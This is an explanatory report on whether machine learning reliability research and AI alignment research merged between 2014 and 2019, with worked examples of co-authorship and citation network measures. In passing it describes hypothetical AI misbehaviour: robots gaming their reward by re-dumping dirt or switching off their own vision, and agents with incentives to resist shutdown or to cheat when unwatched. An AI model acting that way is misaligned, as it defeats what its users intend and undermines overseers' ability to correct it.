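# Did machine learning reliability research and AI alignment research merge? Co-authorship and citation evidence, 2014 to 2019

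## The two bodies of research and the question about them

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from data or trial and error, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Between 2014 and 2019, two bodies of research studied how such programs go wrong. *Reliability research* aims to make learning systems behave dependably. In this report, it covers safe reinforcement learning, robustness, and the formal verification of neural networks. *Alignment research* aims to make AI systems, especially future and more capable ones, pursue what people intend. By 2019, the two shared some vocabulary, workshops, and authors.

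If the two research communities merged into one field, ties, citations and newcomers would have flowed in both directions. If one recruited from the other, it would have grown by drawing in individuals while the other stayed much as it was. The two may also have grown side by side, with only a little exchange between them.

No published study seems to measure the links between these two fields from 2014 to 2019. The evidence has to come from partial sources: maps of neighbouring fields, studies of later years, counts from single workshops, and individual papers with authors or references from both fields. Most of the people who produced these sources were studying other questions.

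Both groups also describe their work as "safety", so this report doesn't use that word as a name for either of them. Philosophers still disagree about what it covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harms from AI, fits badly with how safety researchers themselves think and talk.

### Reliability research

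In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. From these it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The usual goal is to maximize the expected return, E(Σ γᵗrₜ), where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning such policies when it is also important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", both during learning and afterwards.

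Their recurring example is a robot helicopter learning to hover. To learn, it has to try actions whose results it does not know, and a common method is to take the best known action most of the time and a random one otherwise. A helicopter that does this can crash constantly, and after a crash it cannot pick itself up and try again.

One family of remedies changes the agent's goal. García and Fernández take an example from a 1994 paper by Heger, in which two policies have expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. The first is better by the ordinary criterion of expected return. But its worst outcome is 44 + 2γ, while the second never does worse than 310 + 2γ, so the second is better by a worst-case criterion, even though its expected return is one point lower. Other remedies keep the goal and change how the agent explores, for instance by having it ask a teacher for advice when its confidence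 is low. None of these remedies began as a response to the alignment debate. The journal received the survey in December 2013, and the risk-sensitive methods in it go back to work from 1972.

Robustness research studies whether a system still works when its inputs shift, either by accident or deliberately. Its best-known problem is the adversarial example, an input altered very slightly in the way most likely to mislead the system, so that it gives a wrong answer with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added an invisibly faint pattern to a photograph that an image classifier had labelled a panda, and the classifier labelled the altered copy a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this result.

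Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is mostly arithmetic. A simple classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every input value by a tiny amount ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, the changes all push the total the same way. With n input values and weights of average size m, the total moves by εmn. A photograph has so many pixels that the total can move a lot even though no pixel changes by more than ε. For deep networks, they replaced the weights with the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of altered pictures of handwritten digits. Training it on such images reduced the figure to 17.9%, though the network still assigned high confidence to its remaining mistakes.

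Formal verification looks for a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in some range, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied formal verification to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks are hard to verify because of a component called the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU has two possible states, so a naive proof splits into 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs, and each ACAS Xu network has 300. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. It temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU rule, corrects them step by step, and splits into cases only where it has to.

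With this method, Katz and colleagues proved that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small adversarial changes do not alter the network's advice. So research on verification and robustness already overlapped by 2017. These lines of research have continued. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, review two of them as one subject, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the verification method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

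### Alignment research

A machine that provably meets its specification may still be useless. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (*AI Magazine*, 2015), Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and learns to dump its dirt on the floor and clean it up again, repeatedly. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment meets assumptions φ, then behaviour meets requirements ψ". The robot's behaviour meets ψ, but ψ counts dirt collected when the owner wanted a clean floor. Nobody can prove ψ correct, because that would require a separate formal statement of what people find desirable, and none exists.

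In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask, "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" They propose learning the reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on the learned reward. They want methods that keep working for agents with superhuman abilities, whose results a user can no longer judge unaided, so they suggest that agents trained earlier in the same way should help with the judging. Their list of problems includes two that García and Fernández did not raise about their helicopter: an agent may have an incentive to stop people from switching it off, and another may have an incentive to cheat when nobody is watching.

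The two bodies of work overlap. Leike and colleagues name formal verification as one of five ways to establish trust in an agent, and Russell and colleagues class the vacuum cleaner example as short-term research on robustness. The two bodies differ more clearly in their intellectual origins. Leike and colleagues trace their problem from Isaac Asimov's fiction through the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to a first formal treatment by Dewey in 2011, while García and Fernández trace theirs through control and decision theory.

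### From 2014 to 2019

In 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Goodfellow and colleagues released their paper on adversarial examples that December.

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced an open letter (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), called for work on AI that is "robust and beneficial" and pointed to the document by Russell and colleagues for examples. Bostrom signed it, as did the president of the main AI association and senior researchers at Google and DeepMind. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, described the signatories as "AI scientists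 and AI safety researchers", which suggests that people close to the letter still saw two groups. Signing also took little effort, since it required only agreement with a page of text and no joint work on a paper.

Russell and colleagues gave the two sides a common topic by listing verification among both short-term and long-term research problems. The hard case in the long-term list is a system that rewrites itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle there, because a powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly be used to verify a similar one.

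Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, went further and put problems of both kinds into one research agenda under the heading of "accidents". They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is quicker (side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might be unable to ask people often enough what they want thrown out (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting (safe exploration), or carry habits from an office onto a factory floor (distributional shift). Amodei and colleagues could review a sizable older literature on the last two problems, but found much less on side effects and reward hacking. The agenda therefore placed an established body of reliability work next to a newer and thinner set of questions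 about objectives.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) distinguished its approach from those of two other groups. It described a "futurist community", including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as working at a more philosophical level and not focusing much on modern machine learning. It also noted that engineers of physical systems had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system but had mostly not studied learning systems. The following year, Katz and colleagues applied formal verification to neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. A 2016 NeurIPS workshop, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, used another label, "reliability engineering".

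Two events in the autumn of 2018 point in opposite directions on whether the fields merged. On 27 September, Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind. The post gave both fields shared labels by sorting safety problems into three areas: specification (defining what the system is for), robustness (withstanding disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system in use). On 29 October, the AI Alignment Forum opened after a beta that had begun in July, giving alignment researchers their own venue. It replaced an earlier site, the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described a hub for technical alignment research that would make it easier for new people to start.

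By 2019, these labels were in use at two of the field's main conferences. The ICML session *Safe Machine Learning* taught the same division, as did an ICLR workshop whose organisers wanted to bring "near and long term" safety researchers together. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) lists safe exploration, verification and worst-case robustness under robustness, and reward hacking, side effects and preference learning under specification. This is only one scheme, but it separates most reliability research from most alignment research.

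Krakovna also counted the 35 papers that the workshop accepted. Five dealt with long-term safety or value alignment, even though the event was designed to mix the two fields. Fourteen were on adversarial examples, 3 on safe reinforcement learning, 2 on verification, and 11 on neighbouring topics such as interpretability and fairness. About 100 people came. A single workshop is a poor sample of two fields, and Krakovna notes that half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, which skewed the result.

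Even that count depends on who sorts the papers. In one of the five alignment papers, by Vanessa Kosoy, an agent avoids irreversible traps by handing some decisions to an outside advisor. García and Fernández had surveyed a family of methods in which a learner asks a teacher for help for much the same reason. Another of the five, by Kenton and colleagues, tests whether reinforcement learners avoid catastrophes in environments they have not encountered. A different reader could classify both alignment papers as safe reinforcement learning, which would reduce the alignment count from five to three.

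At least one other meeting of this sort took place that year. In their call for *SafeAI 2019*, held in Honolulu in January, the organisers asked researchers to "bridge short-term with long-term issues". The programme in CSER's *SafeAI 2019* includes an invited talk by Ian Goodfellow on adversarial robustness for AI safety. Goodfellow was also an invited speaker at the ICLR workshop. This may be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if only a few people worked in both bodies of research.

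### Two accounts of where AI safety came from

Historians have a reason to care, because two accounts of the field's origins are in circulation and they give reliability research very different parts.

Ahmed and colleagues treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They study it through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They trace its roots to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly now) and the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They write that overlapping communities with these interests have "merged", but they do not examine whether robustness or verification researchers joined them, so their account does not answer this report's question.

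*Contesting AI Safety*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, draws on Ahmed and colleagues and traces the underlying fear to a 1960 essay by Wiener. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and abandoned academia's habits, including some good ones. If that is right, their joint papers with university verification groups should be rare.

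The rival account starts from engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, see AI safety as a continuation of older work on safe technology, such as aircraft and medicines. Pushmeet Kohli, who led research at DeepMind, took a similar line in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which compared AI to a bridge: nobody hands the job of keeping a bridge up to a separate team of "bridge not falling down engineers". (80,000 Hours is a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, so the engineering view was reaching the audience that Ahmed and colleagues describe.)

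In the first account, the reliability researchers who appear in alignment research around 2016 seem to have joined a project that others had started. In the second, the alignment researchers came later, adopted an existing engineering tradition and gave it a new motive. Each account may be accurate about the people it follows. Publication records can be used to check both without relying on anyone's memory of who was there first, or on which community the historian knows.

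### Authors, papers and links

Studies of such records mostly use networks, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. In a co-authorship network, the points are researchers, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. A paper with n authors adds at most n(n − 1)/2 lines. García and Fernández's survey adds one. *Reluplex* has five authors and adds ten, all between researchers at Stanford.

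In a citation network, the points are papers, and a directed line runs from each paper to the earlier ones in its reference list. Leike and colleagues cite Szegedy's work on adversarial inputs, which creates a link from alignment to robustness but none the other way. They cite it in passing, as a known weakness of current methods that does not undermine their argument, but the network records the link just as it would if they had taken a central idea from that work.

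A cluster is a group of points with more lines to each other than to points outside the group. Two fields that cite each other heavily tend to fall into one cluster, but two fields that rely on the same older work may do so too. García and Fernández discuss research by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on learning from a teacher's demonstrations because it kept helicopters from crashing. Leike and colleagues also cite Abbeel and Ng, but for using demonstrations to tell a machine what its user wants. This shared source does not show that either group had read the other's work.

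## What merging and recruitment would each look like in publication data

A shared source, a joint workshop or a few authors who published in both fields would fit almost any account of how reliability and alignment research were related. Publication records help to choose between accounts only if those accounts imply different patterns of co-authorship and citation. Five histories are plausible for 2014 to 2019, and they differ on who moved between the fields, who cited whom, and how much of the contact depended on a few people.

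### Five possible histories

In a merger, people in each field take up the other's problems, and eventually new doctoral students no longer have to choose between the two. Recruitment is more one-sided, with researchers moving mainly from one field into the other. Here, recruitment into alignment research is more likely because that field was newer and apparently smaller, but researchers could have moved in the opposite direction.

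Both fields could have grown in parallel simply because machine learning was expanding, with no more contact between them than at the start. Borrowed vocabulary would look much the same in the data, except that authors in one field would start using the other's terms. A verification paper might open with a sentence about "AI safety" but otherwise be the same as it would have been in 2013.

The remaining possibility is exchange through a few intermediaries, an idea from the history of physics. In *Trading Zone*, the historian Peter Galison describes theorists, experimenters and instrument makers as separate subcultures with their own journals and conferences. They often disagree about what exists and how to prove it, and hardly anyone moves between them. They still work together, which Galison compares to trade between peoples who attach different meanings to the same goods. In one Colombian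 valley, some peasants hid a banknote in their hand during a christening, believing that the priest would baptise the note and that it would later return to its owner. A landowner's shop could still sell them eggs, because buyer and seller only had to agree on the exchange. Galison calls the setting for such local agreements a trading zone.

A trading zone can be very small. Around 1990, algebraic geometers and string theorists each calculated how many third-degree curves fit on a certain surface. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. According to Galison's *Trading with the Enemy*, the two groups had only this disputed number in common, since neither understood the other's methods. Then the mathematicians found an error in their computer program and arrived at the physicists' answer. Within a few years the two groups had joint papers, conferences and graduate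 programmes.

Galison insists that such growth is not guaranteed. Biochemistry became a field in which a student can start a career, but "neutronics", which nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to build after 1945, more or less vanished. Exchange through intermediaries may therefore be the start of a merger or all that ever happens, and records that stop in 2019 might look the same in both cases.

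A trading zone can also be hard to distinguish from borrowed vocabulary. Galison discusses plants and animals that California amateurs collected and professionals in several fields used for their own purposes. The collections passed between groups but never became a field, and they came with no common rules for combining them. Reliability and alignment researchers could share a word like "robustness" in the same way. In a trading zone, they would also share a procedure for using the word, such as a way of generating adversarial inputs or a format for stating a property to be proved.

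| History | Observed-to-expected ratio | Direction of citation | Who changes topic | Where newcomers publish first | Cross ties after removing the main bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Rises towards 1, however one labels the authors | Both ways | People from both fields | In either field, and soon in both | Most remain |
| Recruitment into alignment | Rises if authors keep the label of their first field; stays low if they take that of their present one | Mostly from alignment to reliability | Reliability researchers | Recruits start in reliability | Most disappear |
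| Parallel growth | Stays low | Little either way | Almost nobody | In the field where they stay | Few existed to begin with |
| Borrowed vocabulary | Stays low | Passing references to a few famous papers | Almost nobody, though the wording changes | In the field where they stay | Few existed to begin with |
| Exchange through intermediaries | Rises somewhat, but stays well below 1 | Both ways, through a few papers | A few people, who keep working in both fields | Mostly in the field where they stay | Most disappear |

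Real fields may show more than one of these patterns. For example, alignment research could have recruited researchers from robustness while growing in parallel with verification, and a single figure for all of reliability research would average the two patterns.

The last column cannot separate recruitment from exchange through intermediaries, because both depend on a small number of people. The bridges' later publications are better evidence, since recruits stop publishing on reliability while intermediaries continue in both fields. An analyst also has to decide in advance how many bridges to remove, and compare the loss of ties with the loss from removing the same number of authors at random, because any network loses ties when its busiest members are removed.

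Field size also affects citation shares, because the larger field offers more papers to cite. Suppose that 900 reliability papers and 100 alignment papers each cite ten others without regard to field. The alignment papers then make 100 × 10 × 0.9 = 900 citations to reliability research, and the reliability papers make 900 × 10 × 0.1 = 900 citations to alignment research. The totals are equal, even though nine-tenths of the references in alignment papers go to reliability research and only one-tenth of those in reliability papers go to alignment research. Comparing only the shares would make the citations look one-sided when equal numbers went in each direction.

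Age also distorts the comparison. García and Fernández could not have cited Leike and colleagues, who published three years later. A newer field nearly always cites an older one more than the older one cites it, at least at first, so a fair test would count only citations to papers from the same few recent years.

### The observed-to-expected ratio

The number of co-authorships between the two fields rises whenever the fields grow. The observed-to-expected ratio corrects for this by dividing the share of co-authorships that cross fields by the share that would cross if researchers chose co-authors regardless of field.

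Every tie has two ends, one at each author. Let p be the share of all tie-ends that belong to reliability researchers, and q the share that belong to alignment researchers, so that p + q = 1. If field made no difference, a tie would run from a reliability end to an alignment end with probability pq, and from an alignment end to a reliability end with the same probability. The expected cross share is therefore 2pq, and

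ratio = (cross ties ÷ all ties) ÷ 2pq.

A ratio of 1 means that field has no bearing on who writes with whom, and 0 means that nobody writes across the divide.

An invented example has 900 ties within reliability research, 80 within alignment research and 20 across the two fields. These 1,000 ties have 2,000 ends. Reliability researchers hold 2 × 900 + 20 = 1,820 of them, so p = 0.91 and q = 0.09. The expected cross share is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.164. The observed share is 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02. The ratio of observed to expected is about 0.12, so the two fields have roughly an eighth of the cross ties they would have if field did not matter.

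If all three counts quadruple, to 3,600, 320 and 80, cross ties rise from 20 to 80. The ratio is still 0.12, because p, q and the observed share have not changed. An increase in joint papers is therefore not enough, on its own, to show merging.

Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* uses a closely related coefficient, r, which equals 1 minus this ratio. Newman calculates r = 0.621 for race in a 1992 study of heterosexual partnerships in San Francisco, a ratio of about 0.38. For American college football teams, which mostly play others in their own regional conference, r is 0.586, a ratio of about 0.41. A ratio of 0.12 would indicate a much sharper division than either.

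Studies of international science have used ratios of this kind for decades. *An empirical review of the different variants of the Probabilistic Affinity Index* (Chinchilla-Rodríguez, Bu and colleagues, 2020) traces them to a 1992 study by Luukkonen and colleagues of co-authorship among the 30 most productive countries. Their formula for countries x and y was (C_xy × T) ÷ (C_x × C_y), where C_xy is the number of collaborations between the two, C_x and C_y are each country's collaborations with all other countries in the study, and T is the total. A value above 1 means the two countries collaborate more than their size and general openness would predict.

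Luukkonen's version leaves out collaborations within a country, but a ratio for two fields has to include those within each field. Without them, every collaboration would join the same two fields, so all four numbers in the ratio would be equal and the result would always be 1.

The drawback, which Chinchilla-Rodríguez and colleagues describe for countries, is that the result then depends on how much each group collaborates internally. In the invented example, if alignment researchers write more with each other, so that their internal ties double from 80 to 160 and nothing else changes, the ratio falls from 0.12 to 0.07. If ties within reliability double instead, the ratio stays at about 0.12. The measure is much more sensitive to habits in the smaller field, where a few new research groups or a fashion for longer author lists could look like withdrawal from the other field.

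Papers with many authors can push the ratio in the opposite direction. One paper with five authors from each field adds 25 cross ties and 20 internal ones, assuming none had written together before. Adding these to the original 1,000 ties raises the ratio from 0.12 to 0.22. Newman's methods for estimating the error on r treat each tie as a separate observation, which would make such a jump look far more certain than it is. Fractional counting, which divides a fixed amount of credit among a paper's authors, reduces the problem. Chinchilla-Rodríguez and colleagues note that with large data sets, the choice between fractional and full counting can lead to quite different conclusions.

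The results also depend on which researchers the network includes. Luukkonen's group warned that a country's position changes if a study omits one of its important partners. Here, the important partners might include researchers on interpretability or fairness, who also had papers at the workshop that Krakovna counted.

### Labelling authors who move

So far, each author has been assigned to one field. Recruitment means people change fields, so a study of it needs a rule for labelling those who do.

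In a variant of the enlarged example, some reliability researchers move into alignment and, in the next period, form 300 ties with alignment researchers. The ties that don't involve these movers are 3,400 within reliability, 220 within alignment and 80 other cross ties. The total is still 4,000.

| Rule for the movers | Ties within reliability | Ties within alignment | Cross ties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
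| Before anyone moves | 3,600 | 320 | 80 | 0.12 |
| Movers keep the label of their first field | 3,400 | 220 | 380 | 0.52 |
| Movers take the label of their present field | 3,400 | 520 | 80 | 0.08 |
| The analyst leaves the movers out | 3,400 | 220 | 80 | 0.17 |

If movers still count as reliability researchers after they move, their 300 ties are cross ties. The observed share is then 380 ÷ 4,000 = 0.095, the expected share is about 0.184, and the ratio is 0.52. A reader who saw the ratio rise from 0.12 to 0.52 would probably conclude that the fields had merged. If movers count as alignment researchers, the same 300 ties are internal, the ratio drops to 0.08, and the fields would appear to be drifting apart. Both calculations use the same people and papers, so it is only the labelling rule that makes recruitment look like merging in the first.

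Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Labelling researchers by their first field shows where the people in cross-field collaborations came from, while labelling them by their present field shows whether current members of the two communities write together. In a true merger, both figures should rise. If nobody had changed field and the 300 ties had come from people who kept working on reliability, the ratio would be 0.52 under either rule.

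Present-field labels can also be misleading, because people who change topic often keep writing with old colleagues. If 300 of the 3,400 reliability ties joined movers to their former colleagues, switching to present-field labels would turn these into cross ties and give a ratio of 0.33 instead of 0.08, even though no reliability researcher had found a new collaborator. Leaving the movers out still gives 0.17 in this variation, close to the starting point, so leaving them out may be the most useful of the three calculations for detecting recruitment. It is also a simple version of the test that removes the main bridges.

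Identifying a researcher's first field can be difficult. Luukkonen's group noted that researchers who go abroad for their doctorates publish many papers with their supervisors there. Similarly, a student who already cared about alignment might have trained and first published in a verification group because few alignment groups existed. The student would then wrongly appear in the publication data as a reliability researcher who later moved to alignment.

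Field labels can also be circular. If a study assigns each author a field based on all of their papers, a joint paper affects the labels that are then used to decide whether it links two fields. Using only earlier papers avoids this but leaves first-time authors without a label. In young fields that could exclude many people, including students, the group in which a merger should be most visible.

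### Signs of merging in other sciences

Researchers have detected mergers between fields and the formation of new ones elsewhere, and their results give some idea of what to look for and how long either might take.

The clearest case of fusion is neuroscience. Rosvall and Bergstrom (2008), in *Mapping change in large networks*, studied about 35 million citations among some 7,000 journals from 1997 to 2007. They sorted the journals into clusters by citation, then did the same for about 1,000 copies of the network in which they randomly varied the number of citations on each link around its real value. They treated a journal's place in a cluster as significant only if it stayed with the same core group in at least 95% of the copies. Without such a check, a few chance citations could make two fields appear to join.

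The old classification of neuroscience journals stopped fitting before a new one appeared. In 2001, 102 of these journals were in the cluster for molecular and cell biology, and the placement was significant for 84 of them. Another 80 were in neurology and 36 in psychology. By 2003 most of the 102 were still in molecular and cell biology, but the placement was significant for only 5. In 2005 they combined with neurology and part of psychology in a separate neuroscience cluster, which became the fifth-largest field in the sciences.

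Molecular biology and psychology both survived as fields after parts of them broke away and fused, a messier outcome than two whole fields becoming one. Similarly, work on safe exploration could have joined alignment research while most work on adversarial examples remained separate. A measure that treats reliability research as a single block would largely miss this kind of partial merger.

A study of 2014 to 2019 might miss a slow merger, since fields that were still separate in 2019 could have been at an early stage of one. Rosvall and Bergstrom note that neuroscientists had been integrating their disciplines since the 1950s, but that this came to dominate citation patterns only in the decade they studied. Their method also puts each journal in exactly one cluster, even if it serves two fields equally. *Mapping change in higher-order networks with multilevel and overlapping communities*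 (2023) extends their diagrams to overlapping clusters, which would suit researchers and venues that belong to both fields.

Co-authorship offers a different sign. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) followed eight fields from their beginnings, including string theory, quantum computing and carbon nanotubes. Each successful field began as scattered groups of co-authors, most of which later joined into one giant component, in which a chain of joint papers links any two authors. The exception was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature. Its researchers never formed a giant component, although it had 871 publications and 1,637 authors, more than research on H5N1 bird flu in the same data.

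An earlier report on the same project, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* by Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), measures how collaboration ties increase as a field grows. It fits the rule ties = A × (authors)^α, where A is a constant for each field. With α = 1, the number of ties per author stays the same. Cosmological inflation had α = 1.38, so ties per author rose by about 30% each time the number of authors doubled. Bird flu had 1.05 and cold fusion 0.99. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that concern about a pandemic had brought the flu researchers together before they had many concepts or techniques of their own. Alignment research also started from a shared concern, so its ties per author might grow slowly too, though eight fields are weak evidence for a general rule.

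In *Ideas That Bind*, a short account of this work for general readers, Kaiser and Bettencourt describe the sudden joining-up as the point at which a trading zone lets specialists combine their skills. They are more optimistic than Galison about where this trade leads. They also warn against relying on keywords to find new fields, because early papers often describe new ideas in old terms. Borrowed vocabulary is the opposite problem, in which researchers apply new terms to work that has not changed.

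A giant component containing both reliability and alignment researchers would be weak evidence that the fields had merged. If each field already has a large connected component, a single joint paper connects the two. Bettencourt and Kaiser call the transition to a giant component a necessary but probably insufficient sign of a breakthrough, since very large collections of papers from many fields can go through it too. Their explanation, that postdoctoral researchers link distant groups by moving between institutions every few years, also makes the transition less specific to any one field.

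A later study of nine fields, *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015), found the transition both in nanotechnology and in carbon nanotube research, which is part of nanotechnology. A connected network can therefore be a field, a subfield or a union of several fields. The size at which the network formed ranged from 18 authors for bird flu to 6,285 for sustainability science, so there is no standard size to look for. Near the transition, the networks looked like strings of tight groups with weak links between neighbours. A field that is just forming would therefore depend heavily on a few bridges, as a trading zone does, and only later records could show whether more links formed around them.

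In *Quantifying social group evolution*, Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007) followed groups through time, which a study of recruitment also needs to do. They used phone records and 142 months of papers by more than 30,000 authors from an online archive of condensed-matter physics. Their method lets a person belong to several groups at once. To match groups from one month to the next, they combined the two months' networks, looked for groups in the combined network and paired the old and new groups that fell inside the same one. They could then record when groups formed, grew, shrank, merged, split and dissolved.

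"Quantifying Social Group Evolution" (2007) measured a group's continuity between two dates by dividing the number of people who were members on both dates by the number who were members on either. A group of ten that loses two people and gains two has eight members in common out of twelve, a continuity of 0.67. Small groups lasted longest when their membership hardly changed, but large ones lasted longest when it changed constantly. High turnover in reliability research between 2014 and 2019 would therefore not mean that the field was dissolving into another.

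Palla and colleagues also found that members with a larger share of their ties outside a group were more likely to leave it. A reliability researcher with many alignment co-authors in 2016 might be an intermediary, but might equally be a recruit who had not yet left reliability research. Among the physicists, groups survived longest with an intermediate amount of outside collaboration. Cross ties may help a group remain separate, so some increase in the ratio would be compatible with merging, recruitment or continued separation. Most of this evidence concerns circles of collaborators rather than whole fields (one group that lasted 52 months had a core of three people), so it may not apply directly to fields.

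### Whether collaboration changes minds

Suppose a robustness researcher writes a paper with an alignment researcher in 2017 and turns to reward hacking in 2018. The collaboration may have led to the change of topic. Or the robustness researcher may have been worried about reward hacking for years, and that worry led to both the joint paper and the change of topic. The second explanation is an example of *homophily*, the sociologists' term for the tendency of similar people to form ties.

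Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey. If Joey jumps off a bridge and Ian follows, Ian may have copied Joey, or they may have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing, which gives both a good reason to jump.

Shalizi and Thomas's proof concerns hidden traits. In the research example, the hidden trait is a private interest in alignment, which affects both whom people write with and what they work on later. The joint paper is therefore evidence that the robustness researcher has this interest, so the alignment researcher's topics in 2017 will help to predict the robustness researcher's topics in 2018 even if neither influenced the other. Controlling for the robustness researcher's earlier papers does not solve this, because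 those papers reveal the interest only in part. The proof shows that without strong assumptions, no amount of data on ties and behaviour alone can separate influence from shared interest.

If alignment researchers' past topics predicted their co-authors' later topics better than the reverse, that would not by itself show that influence flowed from alignment to reliability. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler had inferred influence from a similar asymmetry in obesity among friends. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning by simulating a network with no influence in it. Each person had a hidden trait between 0 and 1, and the chance of a potential friendship was one-half for two people with the same trait but only about 5% for two at opposite extremes. The asymmetry appeared anyway. It can arise when the people whom others name as friends differ systematically from those who name them, as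 prominent researchers probably differ from their junior co-authors.

A shared environment can produce the same pattern. People with ties to each other also tend to share surroundings that affect them both, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats as a separate problem from homophily. For example, two researchers at one company might write together and then both turn to alignment because their employer had started to fund it.

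In a study of publications, "recruitment" can only mean that reliability researchers moved into alignment and few moved back. Publication data cannot show that alignment researchers persuaded them to move. Some may have already wanted to work on alignment and only needed a respectable place to publish.

Better evidence would have to come from outside the co-authorship network. Interviews, old talks or blog posts might show what people cared about before they collaborated, but even rich records can fall short. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an online service on 46 characteristics, far more than publication databases record about each person, and point out that any unrecorded trait could still account for part of the apparent influence.

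A comparison group would also help. Shalizi and Thomas mention a method that looks at a third person who is as similar to the first as the second is, but who presumably has no influence on the first. Among reliability researchers who attended the same workshops, one could compare those who wrote papers with alignment researchers to those who never did. If both groups moved into alignment at the same rate, the joint papers probably had little effect on who moved.

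The best cases for telling merging from recruitment would be collaborations that researchers did not choose because of a shared outlook. Galison describes how the theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger had to work with radio engineers on radar during the Second World War. The engineers replaced complicated components with simpler ones that had the same inputs and outputs. Schwinger learned to calculate that way and later used the approach in quantum electrodynamics, where he said the radar work had been important. Because the war had brought them together, a prior taste for engineering is a less likely explanation for his change in method. Between 2014 and 2019, the nearest equivalent might be a company reorganisation that put reliability and alignment researchers on one team.

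## Choosing which papers count as reliability or alignment research

Calculating a ratio of cross ties requires a list of the papers in each field, and neither field has an agreed list. ETO, a project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that tracks AI research, points out that there is no *Journal of AI Safety* and that the main research repositories have no safety category. Anyone who studies these fields therefore has to devise their own rule for choosing papers, and that rule alone can determine whether the fields appear to have merged.

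Three counts of AI safety papers from 2019 range from 9 to 92, partly because they used different rules for what to include. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, found 31 publications by searching Scopus, a large database of mainly peer-reviewed work, for two phrases. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, compiled largely by hand and released in December 2020, has 92 technical papers from 2019. A language model that sorted the papers from three leading machine learning conferences put only 9 in its AI safety class. The lists also cover different venues, so definitions don't explain the whole gap. A network built from one list could look very different from a network built from another.

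Suppose that in 2018 four university researchers present a way of training image classifiers so that adversarial examples fool them less often. Their abstract includes the terms "machine learning", "robust" and "adversarial examples", and a remark that a misread road sign could cause a crash. It does not mention AI safety or more capable future systems. A leading conference accepts the paper. This is plainly reliability research, but it would qualify under only some of the rules.

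### Keyword searches

Azmi and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and found 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025, 67 of them from 2014 to 2019. The imaginary robustness paper would not be included because it contains neither phrase, but a single mention of "AI safety" in its abstract would have qualified it.

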